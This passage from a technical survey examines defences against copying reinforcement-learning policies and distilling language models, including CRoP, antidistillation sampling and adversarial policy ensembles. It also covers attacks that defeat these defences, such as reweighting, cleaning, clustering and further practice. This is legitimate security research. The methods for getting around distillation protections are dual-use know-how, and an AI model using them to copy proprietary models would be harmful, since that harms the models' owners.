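To turn a limit per step into a limit on the return, one needs an identity known as the performance-difference lemma. Let V and Q be the values of the original policy, and let the randomised policy pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The original policy's value at the start can be written as

V(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ [V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)],

because everything after the first term cancels. Subtracting the rewards that the randomised policy collects, Σₜ γᵗrₜ, gives

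V(s₀) − Σₜ γᵗrₜ = Σₜ γᵗ [V(sₜ) − (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁))].

On average, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) equals Q(sₜ, aₜ), by the definition of a Q-value. The expected loss is therefore the discounted sum of the gaps V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) along the randomised policy's path. Each gap is zero when CRoP plays the policy's own action and less than ρ when it plays a substitute, which happens with probability 1 − δ at most. The weights γᵗ sum to 1/(1 − γ), so

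expected loss ≤ (1 − δ)ρ / (1 − γ).

With δ = 0.7, ρ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.3 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.3. The significance of this bound depends on the policy's return. If the policy receives a reward of 1 at every step, its return is 100, and the bound is a negligible 0.3% of that. If the task gives a single reward of 1 at the end, the bound is at least 30% of the return. The owner therefore has to set ρ in proportion to the return available from the task.

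Piazza and Behzadan give two bounds of their own. The first, (1 − δ)ρ, covers a single diversion. The second, N(1 − δ)ρ, adds this up over N steps without discounting, and equals 0.6 for a 200-step CartPole episode at the same settings. Neither limits the loss in undiscounted score, which a customer might care about, because the Q-values themselves are discounted. At γ = 0.99, an action that forfeits a reward of 1 due 460 steps later loses slightly less than 0.01 in Q-value, so it passes the test even though it lowers the undiscounted score by 1.

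All of this assumes exact Q-values, and a trained network only has estimates. If each estimate can be off by as much as e, an action that seems to lose less than ρ may really lose up to ρ + 2e, and the bound becomes

(1 − δ)(ρ + 2e) / (1 − γ).

An error of 0.05 raises the limit in the example from 0.3 to 3.3. The errors probably won't cancel out, because an action is more likely to get onto the list if the network overestimates its value. Diversions also take the agent into states that it rarely saw in training, where its estimates are likely to be worse. Piazza and Behzadan caution that CRoP constrains the expected loss of performance, not the true loss. A PPO policy's second network normally rates states rather than single actions, so the owner would have to train a Q-network first.

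### What the attacker pays

Piazza and Behzadan measure the protection by how much data an imitator has to collect. In their simplified model, the attacker can tell whether an observed action was the policy's own, and can return the system to the same state to try again. Each try yields the policy's own action with probability δ, so collecting t optimal state-action pairs takes about t/δ observations on average. At δ = 0.7, an attacker who wanted 1,000 pairs would need about 1,430 observations, compared with 1,000 without the defence. That is a small obstacle, given that Behzadan and Hsu found that a fivefold cut in the data hardly weakened their tampering attack.

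A real attacker can't see which actions are substitutes, so copying is harder in practice than in the model. However, at δ = 0.7 the policy's own action is the most frequent one in every state, so repeated queries in the same state would reveal it. Piazza and Behzadan also count the trajectories an attacker would need in order to see every combination of optimal and substitute actions, except the one with no optimal action. An episode of T steps has 2ᵀ − 1 of these, or about 10⁶⁰ for 200 steps. This count is a poor measure of how hard real copying is, because a network that has learned what to do in one state will usually choose a sensible action in similar states.

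On paper, lowering δ to 0.1 means the attacker needs ten times the data, while the loss bound rises only from 0.3 to 0.9 and can never exceed ρ/(1 − γ) = 1. But a very low δ no longer adds much randomness. CartPole has two actions, so with δ = 0 CRoP always plays the other action in a near-tie. An observer can learn that rule like any other, and the substitution hides no more than consistently swapping left and right would.

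CRoP also can't make an exact copy of the randomised policy perform badly, whatever the value of δ. The loss budget guarantees that the randomised policy is nearly as good as the original, so an imitator who copies it exactly, including the substitute actions, loses no more performance than the owner does. CRoP can still make imitation slower or less accurate.

### The experiments on three games

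Piazza and Behzadan tested CRoP on double DQN policies for CartPole and the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders. For each policy, they trained one DQfD imitator on demonstrations with CRoP and a control imitator on ordinary demonstrations. The imitators of CRoP policies generally performed worse than the controls early in training.

DQfD's two training stages would explain an early lag. In the first stage, the imitator learns to value the substitute actions as if an expert had chosen them. In the second, it practises for itself and can use the rewards to correct the mistake, so an attacker with a simulator mainly loses time. Piazza and Behzadan tested only DQfD, but they expect CRoP to affect plain supervised imitation too, much as wrong labels in a training set would. An attacker without a simulator would have no second stage in which to repair the damage.

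They also counted, over ten test episodes, how often CRoP found a substitute. The loss bounds in the table assume exact Q-values and γ = 0.99.

| Game (Q-difference version) | δ | ρ | Steps in ten episodes | Steps with a substitute action | Bound on the discounted loss | Data needed, by the t/δ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0 | 0.1 | 8,450 | 92% | 10 | undefined |
| Breakout | 0.5 | 0.02 | 51,686 | 23% | 1 | 2 times |
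| CartPole | 0.7 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 67% | 0.3 | 1.43 times |
| Space Invaders | 0.6 | 0.02 | 26,038 | 39% | 0.8 | 1.67 times |

In Space Invaders, with δ at 0.6, CRoP should try to divert about 40% of the actions, and almost all of these attempts succeeded. Nearly every state had an alternative within 0.02 of the best action. In Breakout, only about half of the attempts succeeded. The amount of randomness a loss budget allows therefore varies a lot between tasks. The CartPole row is inconsistent, because with δ at 0.7 no more than about 30% of the steps should have a substitute. Either the count of substituted steps or the stated δ must be wrong.

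The step counts also give some indication of how much randomisation reduced performance. CartPole gives one point per step and this version stops at 200, so a total of 2,000 steps over ten episodes is a perfect score, and randomisation did not reduce performance there. A run with the positive advantage-inspired threshold and δ = 0.1 totalled 1,938 steps, a loss of about 3%. In Breakout, the ten games lasted about 5,200 steps each at the milder setting and 845 at the harsher one. A game of Breakout ends when the player runs out of balls, so this suggests much worse play, although the number of steps doesn't directly measure the score.

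### Whether CRoP would hide the configuration

Neither Behzadan and Hsu nor Piazza and Behzadan tested configuration inference, so there are only theoretical arguments, on both sides, about whether CRoP would defend against it.

CRoP may well add its noise in the right places. Where one action is much better than the rest, competent policies will mostly choose it, however they were trained. They are more likely to differ where the top actions are nearly tied, and those are the states in which CRoP randomises. In the earlier made-up example, one push to the left favoured learning rate A over B by 9 to 2. If that state is a near-tie for every policy and CRoP runs with δ = 0.7, policies trained with A push left 66% of the time and those trained with B 38%, so the odds drop to about 1.7 to 1. After left pushes in three such states, the odds are 5 to 1 instead of 91 to 1.

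CRoP uses the policy's own Q-values to determine where to randomise. Because these depend on the training configuration, the data-processing inequality doesn't apply. CRoP reveals which other actions have Q-values close to the best action's, in addition to the best action that an undefended policy already reveals.

The fork from the first section, where the agent takes 1 at once or waits for 2, makes the difference concrete. Undefended agents with γ at 0.95 and 0.99 behave alike there. With CRoP at δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, they no longer do:

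| γ | Gap between the two options | Undefended agent waits | Agent with CRoP waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.23 | never | 30% of the time |
| 0.95 | 0.26 | always | 70% of the time |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | always | always |

An observer who sees a single choice now learns 0.33 bits instead of 0.92. But after seeing the agent at the fork twenty times, the observer can distinguish all three values of γ, which was not possible with the undefended policy, because an agent with γ at 0.95 will almost certainly have taken the 1 at least once. An owner who wants to use CRoP against configuration inference would have to repeat the audit with CRoP running on every shadow model and give the classifier long records.

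### Choosing tokens that teach badly

Researchers have tested output perturbation much more thoroughly on language models, again as a defence against copying. A language model trained by reinforcement learning is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a competitor can train a smaller model on this text. This is called distillation, with the copied model as the teacher and the copy as the student.

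Plain noise has an equivalent here, which is to raise the temperature, a setting that spreads the teacher's probability over more tokens. It doesn't work very well. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, found that temperature alone had to push the teacher's accuracy down to 20% before copying did the student more harm than good. Their own method doesn't pick substitutes blindly but favours tokens that are bad to learn from. It goes like this:

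1. Choose a stand-in for the unknown student, called the proxy, with weights θ. Compute the gradient g of its loss on some task, such as a set of maths problems. Moving the weights along g makes the proxy worse at the task.
2. Store two altered copies of the proxy, with weights θ + εg and θ − εg for some small ε.
3. Before each new token, compute for every candidate x

 Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ − εg)] / 2ε.

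4. Draw the token with a probability proportional to exp(log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ(x)), where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ the temperature and λ the strength of the defence.

Step 3 measures how much more likely a token becomes as the proxy gets worse. This identifies tokens that would harm a student trained on them, because both effects depend on the same inner product. A small training step on token x moves the proxy's weights along the gradient of log p(x), so it changes the task loss in proportion to the inner product of that gradient with g. That inner product is also the rate at which log p(x) rises when the weights move along g. The owner can therefore score the whole vocabulary with two runs of the proxy instead of a separate training step for each token.

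The teacher was a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. The proxy and the student came from different model families. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the teacher scored 72%, and a student trained on its ordinary outputs reached up to 52%. When antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4%, the student's score fell to as low as 40%. When a higher temperature lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount, the student still scored 52%. In the comparison where temperature worked only by ruining the teacher's accuracy, antidistillation sampling made copying counterproductive while the teacher still scored 70%.

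This method damages the copy more than CRoP does for each point of performance lost, but it does not bound that loss. The strength λ has no fixed relation to the teacher's accuracy, so the owner has to measure the loss afterwards. Like CRoP, the defence relies on students being smaller than the teacher or learning imperfectly, because a student that reproduced the altered teacher perfectly would have the same accuracy.

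### The cost that accuracy leaves out

Accuracy measures only the final answer, so the text before it can deteriorate without lowering the score. In an example from Savani and colleagues, at a setting with 82% teacher accuracy, a solution about a girl saving for a wallet reads normally apart from a few stray words. At 71%, another of their examples opens with repetitions of "fiber" and a refusal to help with painting charges, then solves the problem correctly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports incoherent grammar, nonsense tokens and loops of repeated words, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports answers to English questions that switched to another language.

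This hardly matters to an owner who sells only final answers. But if customers read or check the reasoning, the measured return leaves out part of what they pay for. An attacker can also learn from visible damage that a defence is in place and where to look for it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* therefore proposes a less conspicuous defence that targets the "thought anchors", the steps on which the rest of the reasoning depends most.

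The method also requires extra computation, which Savani and colleagues describe as minimal because each token needs only two more runs of a smaller model. But in *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that generation took 2.93 times as long as normal on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 3.85 times as long on the harder MATH set.

### Students that clean, reweight and practise

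The original tests assumed that the student would train on the teacher's text unaltered. Three replies from 2026 dropped that assumption. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, kept the original models and data, with 5,231 GSM8K problems and one query for each. In the range of settings they considered usable, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% for a 20% drop in the teacher's. When they deleted the repetitive passages before training, the student's accuracy rose well above the original results. The deletion required no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence.

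Allouah and colleagues left the text unchanged and weighted each solution in the student's training in proportion to exp(ηv). Here η sets how selective the weighting is, and v measures how much training on that solution would reduce the loss on a separate set of problems. This v is the defender's inner product with the sign reversed, computed on the student instead of the proxy. The attacker can therefore use the defence's criterion to find the solutions that the defence failed to spoil. Allouah and colleagues also built a defence that needs less computation, Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's token probabilities with those of a weaker model to reduce the influence of what the teacher has learned and the weaker model hasn't.

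| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, ordinary training | Student, reweighted training | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64 |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.00 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85 |
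| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33 |

On GSM8K, the defence lowers the owner's accuracy by five points. It lowers the ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points, but the reweighting student's by only five. Reweighting is a mild attack that involves no new queries or rewriting, so a more determined attacker could recover more. The MATH results are similar but noisier. Product-of-Experts kept the reasoning more readable, according to a language-model judge whose scores agreed fairly well with a human's on 30 samples.

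The third reply comes from *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), which points out that a serious competitor would go on to train the copy by reinforcement learning, much as Behzadan and Hsu's imitator practises after studying its demonstrations. The teachers in this study were trained directly by reinforcement learning. The researchers set the defence to three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal value, and measured two students on three maths tests. The larger student was tested only at the two milder settings.

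| Average accuracy of the student | Qwen (0.5 billion parameters), after copying | Qwen, after further practice | Llama (3 billion), after copying | Llama, after further practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Copying, no defence | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Copying, low setting | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Copying, mild setting | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
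| Copying, high setting | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

For the Qwen student, further practice completely erased the effect of the low and mild settings. This is only weak evidence against the defence, because there was little benefit for it to remove. A Qwen student reached 40.3% by practice alone, and undefended copying raised that by only 0.3 points on average. The evidence against the defence is stronger on Minerva, one of the harder tests, where undefended copying added 2.5 points after practice and defended copying added nearly as much.

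The Llama results were the opposite. Copying from an undefended teacher added 3.6 points after practice, while students that had copied from a defended teacher finished below those that hadn't copied at all. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this student may have had a worse teacher, and they acknowledge that the defence can work in some cases. However, they doubt that anyone would use it, because it only began to harm the Llama student at settings where the teacher lost at least 10% of its accuracy. Since the two students gave opposite results, it is not settled whether practice breaks the defence, but in both cases the defence greatly reduced the teacher's accuracy.

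Some newer defences change the finished text instead of the sampling. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested its rewritten solutions against a student that paraphrased them first. The paraphrasing made the copy worse because it further broke up the structure of the reasoning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), whose defence corrupts the style of the text, also found that a paraphrasing program didn't undo the damage. In both cases, the people who designed the defence also chose the attack. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can noticeably lower the quality of the reasoning, so this approach can make the text worse for readers too.

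These language-model experiments all measure how well a copy performs, and none of the results above shows whether an observer could still infer the teacher's training settings. Antidistillation sampling has one advantage over CRoP in this respect. It works from the teacher's token probabilities and a separate proxy, so if the owner sets its strength without regard to the secret settings, the data-processing inequality applies and the output can't reveal more about them than the full probabilities would. But the method isn't designed to remove clues to those settings. It penalises tokens that are useful to a student, and a token that is useless for learning maths can still be typical of a model trained with a particular discount factor.

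## Deploying several policies in place of one

CRoP randomises single actions. An owner can instead train several policies that behave differently and draw one at random to play each episode. Customers then always deal with a competent policy, while someone who pools the recordings gets a mixture of behaviours that may not work as a strategy. In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) developed this idea into a defence against policy extraction, but they didn't test whether it also hides the training configuration.

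### Training policies whose average is bad

The defence targets behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. If the cloner doesn't know which member of the ensemble was playing, the best the network can do is to learn a weighted average of the members' action probabilities:

π_o(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s).

Here πᵢ is the i-th member, and wᵢ(s) is the probability that this member is the one playing, given that the agent is in state s. Training then maximises

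J = R(ensemble) − βR(π_o),

where R(ensemble) is the average return when a random member plays each episode, R(π_o) is the return of the averaged clone, and β sets how much return the owner will give up to harm the clone. β should stay below 1. If the clone performed exactly as well as the ensemble, J would equal (1 − β)R(ensemble), and with β above 1 the training would reward the owner's policies for playing badly.

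Zhan and colleagues modified the policy-gradient method, which plays some episodes and then makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. The modified version needs no real observer, because the owner can compute the average policy directly:

1. Play episodes with each member and record the return that follows each action.
2. Play further episodes with the average policy, drawing every action from π_o.
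3. Use the members' episodes for an ordinary policy-gradient step, which makes their successful actions more likely.
4. Use the average policy's episodes for a step in the opposite direction, scaled by β, which makes its successful actions less likely.
5. Repeat with the updated members.

In step 4, the members share the responsibility for each action. If the weights are held fixed,

∇ log π_o(a | s) = Σᵢ [wᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) / π_o(a | s)] ∇ log πᵢ(a | s),

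so the members that were most likely to choose an action change the most.

### Two policies in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has three squares and an exit at each end. The agent loses one point per move and is equally likely to start on any square. One policy always moves the agent left, and another always moves it right. Both take it straight to an exit, but a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability at every step can send it back and forth first.

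| Average number of moves | From the left square | From the middle | From the right square | Over all starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Always right | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Coin toss at every step | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Nearest exit (the optimum) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |

The coin-tossing policy wastes more moves in longer corridors. With nine squares, it needs 18.3 moves on average, while each of the two policies needs 5.

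With β at 0.6, the pair's J in the short corridor is −2 + 0.6 × 3.33 = 0 if the clone tosses a coin at every step. A cloner can copy the optimal policy exactly when it is deployed alone, so J for that policy is −1.33 + 0.6 × 1.33 = −0.53. Training therefore selects the pair, even though the owner's agent then walks 50% further than necessary.

### The grid experiment

Zhan and colleagues trained two policies on a ten-by-ten grid, with β set to 0.6, and gave the cloner a million time steps of data.

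| Policy | Average reward | Steps relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | −9 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble | −15.27 | 1.7 |
| Clone | −45.18 | 5.0 |

If each point counts as one step, the clone needs about three times as many steps as the ensemble, and the ensemble needs about 70% more than an optimal policy. Zhan and colleagues describe the ensemble's members as "near-optimal", which is hard to reconcile with that figure. A courier wouldn't accept a delivery robot whose trips had become 70% longer. In absolute terms, the ensemble needs only 6.27 more steps than the optimal policy, while the clone needs 36.18 more than a copy of the optimal policy would. The cloner therefore loses almost six steps for each one the owner gives up.

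They also describe the demonstrations as "guaranteed to be useless for an external observer", which is an overstatement. Episodes in the experiment stopped after 100 steps, so an average of 45 means that the clone's policy, though poor, reached the goal in more than half of its attempts.

### A well-fitted clone should do better than this

In the corridor, a cloner who trains on recordings of the ensemble gets a different policy from the coin-tossing one. The policy that walks left passes through the left square from every starting point, while the policy that walks right passes through it only when it starts there. Three quarters of the recorded moves in that square therefore go left, towards the nearby exit. The clone learns these proportions, and in the right square it likewise learns to go right three quarters of the time. It still tosses a coin in the middle, but it needs only 2 moves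 on average, the same as the ensemble.

This holds far beyond corridors. Let d(s, a) be the average number of times per episode that the ensemble takes action a in state s, and d(s) the average number of visits to s. With enough data, behavioural cloning learns

π_o(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s).

A policy with these probabilities visits every state and takes every action as often, on average, as the ensemble does. The return depends only on those visits, so the policy earns the same return as the ensemble. *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023) notes that textbooks have reported this equivalence for decades for problems with countably many states and actions. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives ensembles of policies as an example of the complex policies that motivate its proof.

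If the objective uses this clone and all episodes finish, J reduces to (1 − β)R(ensemble), which a single optimal policy maximises, so training would not favour an ensemble. In the corridor, J for the pair falls from 0 to −0.8, below the optimal policy's −0.53.

A time limit can break the equivalence, because the clone has no information about when its episode will end, but the limit can't explain the whole gap in the grid experiment. Let D be the ensemble's average number of steps, H the time limit and p the share of episodes that the ensemble fails to finish. The clone has to continue from the states where those episodes were cut off, and each continuation lasts at most H steps, so a perfectly fitted clone under the same limit averages at most D + pH steps. The unfinished episodes already contribute pH steps to D, so pH is at most D and the clone's average is at most 2D, or 30.5 steps here.

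The clone in the experiment averaged 45. If it started from the same squares as the ensemble and lost one point per step, it did worse than a perfectly fitted clone could have done. Lack of data probably wasn't the reason, since a million steps amount to 10,000 per square. The network may have fitted the data badly, or the average may have weighted both members equally in every square, as the coin-tossing policy does. Or the clone may have always played its most frequent action instead of drawing from the probabilities. It could then get stuck between two squares if most recorded moves in each led to the other. An attacker could correct any of these problems without knowing which policy played which episode, so the threefold gap is weak evidence of protection.

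### Observers who use the whole episode

An observer who looks at more than one step at a time has a further advantage, because the same member plays the whole episode. If the observer knows how each member behaves, Bayes' rule gives the probability that member i played an episode:

P(i | episode) ∝ pᵢ Πₜ πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ),

where pᵢ is the probability of drawing that member. In the corridor, a single move settles the question. If two members differ less starkly, so that one turns left at certain junctions 90% of the time and the other only 10%, three left turns in a row give odds of 729 to 1.

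A real attacker doesn't know the deployed policies in advance, but can guess a grouping of the episodes, fit one policy to each group, reassign each episode to the policy that fits it best, and repeat. The owner can't easily prevent this without weakening the defence, because the average of two policies can only perform badly if the two choose different actions in some states, and those differences help the attacker tell them apart.

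An attacker who sorts the episodes can also get a better policy than the ensemble the owner deployed. In the corridor example, grouping the episodes by direction and copying whichever group leaves each square faster gives the optimal policy.

The attacker may not need to sort. A network that predicts the next action from everything so far in the episode can learn the grouping implicitly. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a weakness of such clones, called latching, that is harmless here. In the paper's example, one of five slot-machine arms is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one, while the learner gets only noisy feedback. The clone picks an arm at random and then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. In the settings where cloning fails, it keeps pulling that arm for 2,000 steps despite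 the feedback, and is right only one time in five.

No member of a policy ensemble is the correct one for a clone to find. A clone that happens to start like the first member and then sticks with that choice keeps playing like that member and performs as well. In the corridor, it takes one step to the left and keeps going left. If the clone fits perfectly, the product of its next-action probabilities over an episode equals the probability of that episode under the ensemble, so it reproduces the ensemble's full behaviour and return.

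Zhan and colleagues themselves discuss observers with memory, and they cite *InfoGAIL* (2017), which had already addressed demonstrations from several near-optimal but distinct policies. It extends generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's and trains the imitator to make the two harder to distinguish. InfoGAIL adds a hidden variable c to the policy, giving π(a | s, c), and learns without labels which value of c goes with which style of behaviour. An attacker who already uses GAIL wouldn't have to change much. According to Wu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues used GAIL to make their copies. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) similarly uses a network that predicts the hidden variable from the state and action.

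*Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (2019) reports the most relevant experiment for an ensemble. It used PPO to train simulated walking robots for eight speeds and mixed 100 trajectories from each. The policies shared many similar state-action pairs, so a single step often wasn't enough to identify the policy that produced it. The paper's imitation method still gradually separated all eight behaviours, and its imitations reached the same speeds as the originals.

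Keeping the number of members secret doesn't help much either. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers the number of intentions behind a set of unlabelled demonstrations by adding groups as the data require. It recovers a reward function for each group rather than copying the actions.

None of these experiments used policies trained to mislead a cloner, so they don't show how well the methods would separate the policies in an adversarial ensemble. Testing one of the methods on Zhan and colleagues' two grid policies would take little compute because the grid is small.

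### Steering angles and other continuous actions

An ensemble may cause more trouble for a cloner when the actions are continuous, such as steering angles. If one policy passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, a network trained to minimise squared error outputs the average angle and drives into the tree. The result about visit counts doesn't apply to this cloner, because the network learns only the mean action and not the probability of each one.

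Robotics researchers have the same problem with human demonstrators, who often solve a task in more than one way. According to *IMLE Policy* (2025), diffusion models have become a dominant approach to this problem. They turn random noise into an action over several steps, so they can produce a left turn or a right turn rather than the average of the two. The paper's own method does this in a single step. In one of its datasets, demonstrators push a T-shaped block left or right from the centre equally often, which is much like the data from an ensemble of two policies.

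These models can still lose some of the behaviours. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) examines why. One type encodes the choice between behaviours in a hidden variable. During training, developers penalise the model for using values that differ too much from those it will draw later. If the penalty is too strong, the information about which behaviour to follow disappears; if it is weaker, the model may never draw the values that some behaviours need. The other type maps noise directly to actions. If this map is smooth, a small change in the noise can't turn a sharp left into a sharp right, so a model that covers many widely separated actions must either jump abruptly between them or produce some intermediate actions that no expert took.

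Many policies with widely separated actions might therefore hinder a generative cloner more than two would. But each policy still has to perform well, and few tasks have dozens of equally good and clearly different solutions. Datres and colleagues wanted to understand cloning rather than prevent it, and their robot experiment had only two behaviours.

*Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) tries to detect bad demonstrations in robot data. When people grasped an object from different sides, several of the methods tested for comparison put the two valid grasps into separate clusters. This separation is a flaw in a quality filter, but it would help someone trying to tell apart the policies in an ensemble.

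### Switching members during an episode

The owner could make the grouping harder by switching members partway through a task. According to *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025), the GAIL methods with a hidden variable assume that its value stays the same for the whole task. Switching would violate this assumption, but other methods can handle it. The same paper lists several hierarchical methods that learn when an agent changes from one sub-policy to another, and *IDIL* (2024) learns from experts with differing hidden intents without needing the recordings to be segmented first.

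Switching also reduces the agent's performance. If the agent in the corridor drew a new member at every step, it would become the coin-tossing policy and need 3.33 moves instead of 2. Switching less often would reduce performance less, but it would give the attacker longer stretches of a single policy's behaviour to analyse.

The problem is worse for a policy behind a programming interface, where the owner has to decide what counts as an episode. Drawing a new member for every request exposes ordinary customers to the dithering. Keeping the same member for a whole session avoids this, but an attacker can then query as many states as the interface allows in one session. All the answers come from the same member, so the attacker gets clean training data without having to sort the answers by member.

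Piazza and Behzadan published CRoP a year after the ensemble paper but did not compare the two defences. They called watermarking the state of the art against policy copying, though it only helps to identify a copy after the theft.

### Members trained with different settings

Training an ensemble's members with different algorithms or hyper-parameters could in principle defend against configuration inference. This is untested, and whether it would work depends on what the attacker wants to know.

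An ensemble in which a single member plays each episode wouldn't prevent an attacker from finding out which settings the owner used. Chen and colleagues' classifier never needed more than one episode, so it would receive the same kind of input as before. It would label some episodes "PPO" and others "DQN", and the attacker would conclude that the ensemble contained both.

The extra members can serve as decoys if the owner wants to protect only one of the configurations. Suppose the secret is one of five equally likely algorithms, and the owner adds a second policy trained with one of the other four, chosen at random. An attacker who identifies both algorithms perfectly still has to guess which one is the secret, and is right half the time instead of always. Of the original 2.32 bits of uncertainty, one remains.

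Deploying a second policy as a decoy only works if the two policies perform equally well. Otherwise an attacker who wants the better configuration can sort the episodes and keep the group with the higher return. A weaker decoy also reduces the owner's return. If it plays half the episodes and earns 90% of the main policy's return, the owner's average return falls by 5%. The owner therefore has to find and train a second configuration that is nearly as good as the first.

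Training all the members with the same settings could make the leak worse. Two members trained from independent seeds provide separate evidence, unlike repeated responses from one policy. In the earlier made-up example, where one push to the left favoured learning rate A by 9 to 2, the odds rise to about 20 to 1 if both members push left. The members of an adversarial ensemble aren't independent, since they learn together and training makes them differ, so the effect could be smaller or reversed. To find out, an owner would have to train whole ensembles as shadow models, which requires at least twice as many policies as auditing a single policy.

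## Changing the network, the algorithm or the training noise

Besides using random actions or ensembles to alter how a policy behaves in use, an owner can change the policy itself. They can transfer it to a different network before release, or train it with another algorithm, added noise or a penalty on revealing behaviour. Only changes to the network and the training settings have been tested directly against configuration inference, and that test wasn't meant to evaluate a defence. The other evidence comes from work on compressing policies and on keeping rewards or facts about the current situation private.

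### Moving the policy into another network

Some changes disguise an architecture without altering what the network computes. The owner can insert layers that pass their input on unchanged, or split one layer into two that together do the same calculation. This takes extra computing time but doesn't change the return. It hides nothing from someone who sees only the actions, because they stay the same, but it might confuse an attacker who has the device. Chen and colleagues list attacks that infer a network's structure from its timing, its power consumption or traces in the processor, and extra layers would change those readings.

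Policy distillation replaces the network altogether. A new network, the student, learns to give the same outputs as the trained policy, the teacher. The owner releases only the student, which can have a different architecture.

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained student networks to copy DQN agents on ten Atari games. The teacher played, and a memory stored up to ten hours of its screens and Q-values. After each new hour of play, the student trained on 10,000 batches from this memory. In total, the student used 500 hours of play, or 27 million decisions, less than half of what the teacher needed for its own training.

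They compared three training targets on four of the games. The student could reproduce the teacher's Q-values, predict only its best action, or match the probabilities softmax(q/τ), where q is the list of Q-values and the temperature τ was 0.01. On Breakout, these students reached 34%, 78% and 95% of the teacher's score. Reproducing the Q-values worked badly because the best action often leads by a tiny margin, and a squared-error loss gives tiny margins little weight. Rusu and colleagues therefore used the probabilities when they made the students smaller:

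| Student's size, relative to the teacher | Average score over ten games, relative to the teacher | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 108.3% | 105.6% | 142.7% | 78.6% |
| 7% | 101.7% | 98.1% | 163.5% | 49.4% |
| 4% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 137.4% | 20.9% |

On average, the student lost no performance until it was very small. But on Space Invaders, the largest of these students lost a fifth of the score and the next largest lost half, so the average doesn't reliably predict the loss on any single task.

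An owner who wants secrecy doesn't have to shrink the network. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) used students with between about 0.25 and 7.5 times as many parameters as the teacher, and the largest were of a different network type. If the device requires a tiny network, the performance loss may be smaller than Rusu and colleagues' results suggest. In *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sun and Fazli trained teacher and student at the same time and report full distillation in most Atari games, with students as small as 1.7% of the teacher's size.

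### What a faithful student still reveals

Distillation should protect the teacher's architecture fairly well, since an attacker who works out the number of layers learns only about the student. Most other settings are harder to hide this way. For example, at the fork from the first section, a teacher trained with a discount factor of 0.99 waits for the larger reward. A faithful student also waits, even though it was trained without a discount factor, so an attacker draws the same conclusion about the discount factor from either policy.

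If the owner chooses the student's settings without regard to the secret ones, the data-processing inequality means that an observer can't learn more about the teacher's configuration from the student than from the outputs it trained on. However, those outputs may contain more than the public would otherwise have seen. Suppose the teacher's two best actions have Q-values of 5.00 and 4.99. A DQN teacher normally plays the first, so observers don't learn how close the second was. With τ at 0.01, the student's targets are probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the owner lets the student draw its actions from these probabilities, an observer can see the near-tie, a weakness CRoP shares. Training the student on best actions alone avoids the problem, but on Breakout it lowered the student's score by another 17 percentage points relative to the teacher's.

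An imperfect student may lose some of the traces of its teacher's training. The students that beat their teachers on Seaquest can't have copied every move. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) also notes that noise in the process can disturb the relative values of the actions. Traces are most likely to disappear in states that the teacher rarely or never visits, because the student has few or no examples from them.

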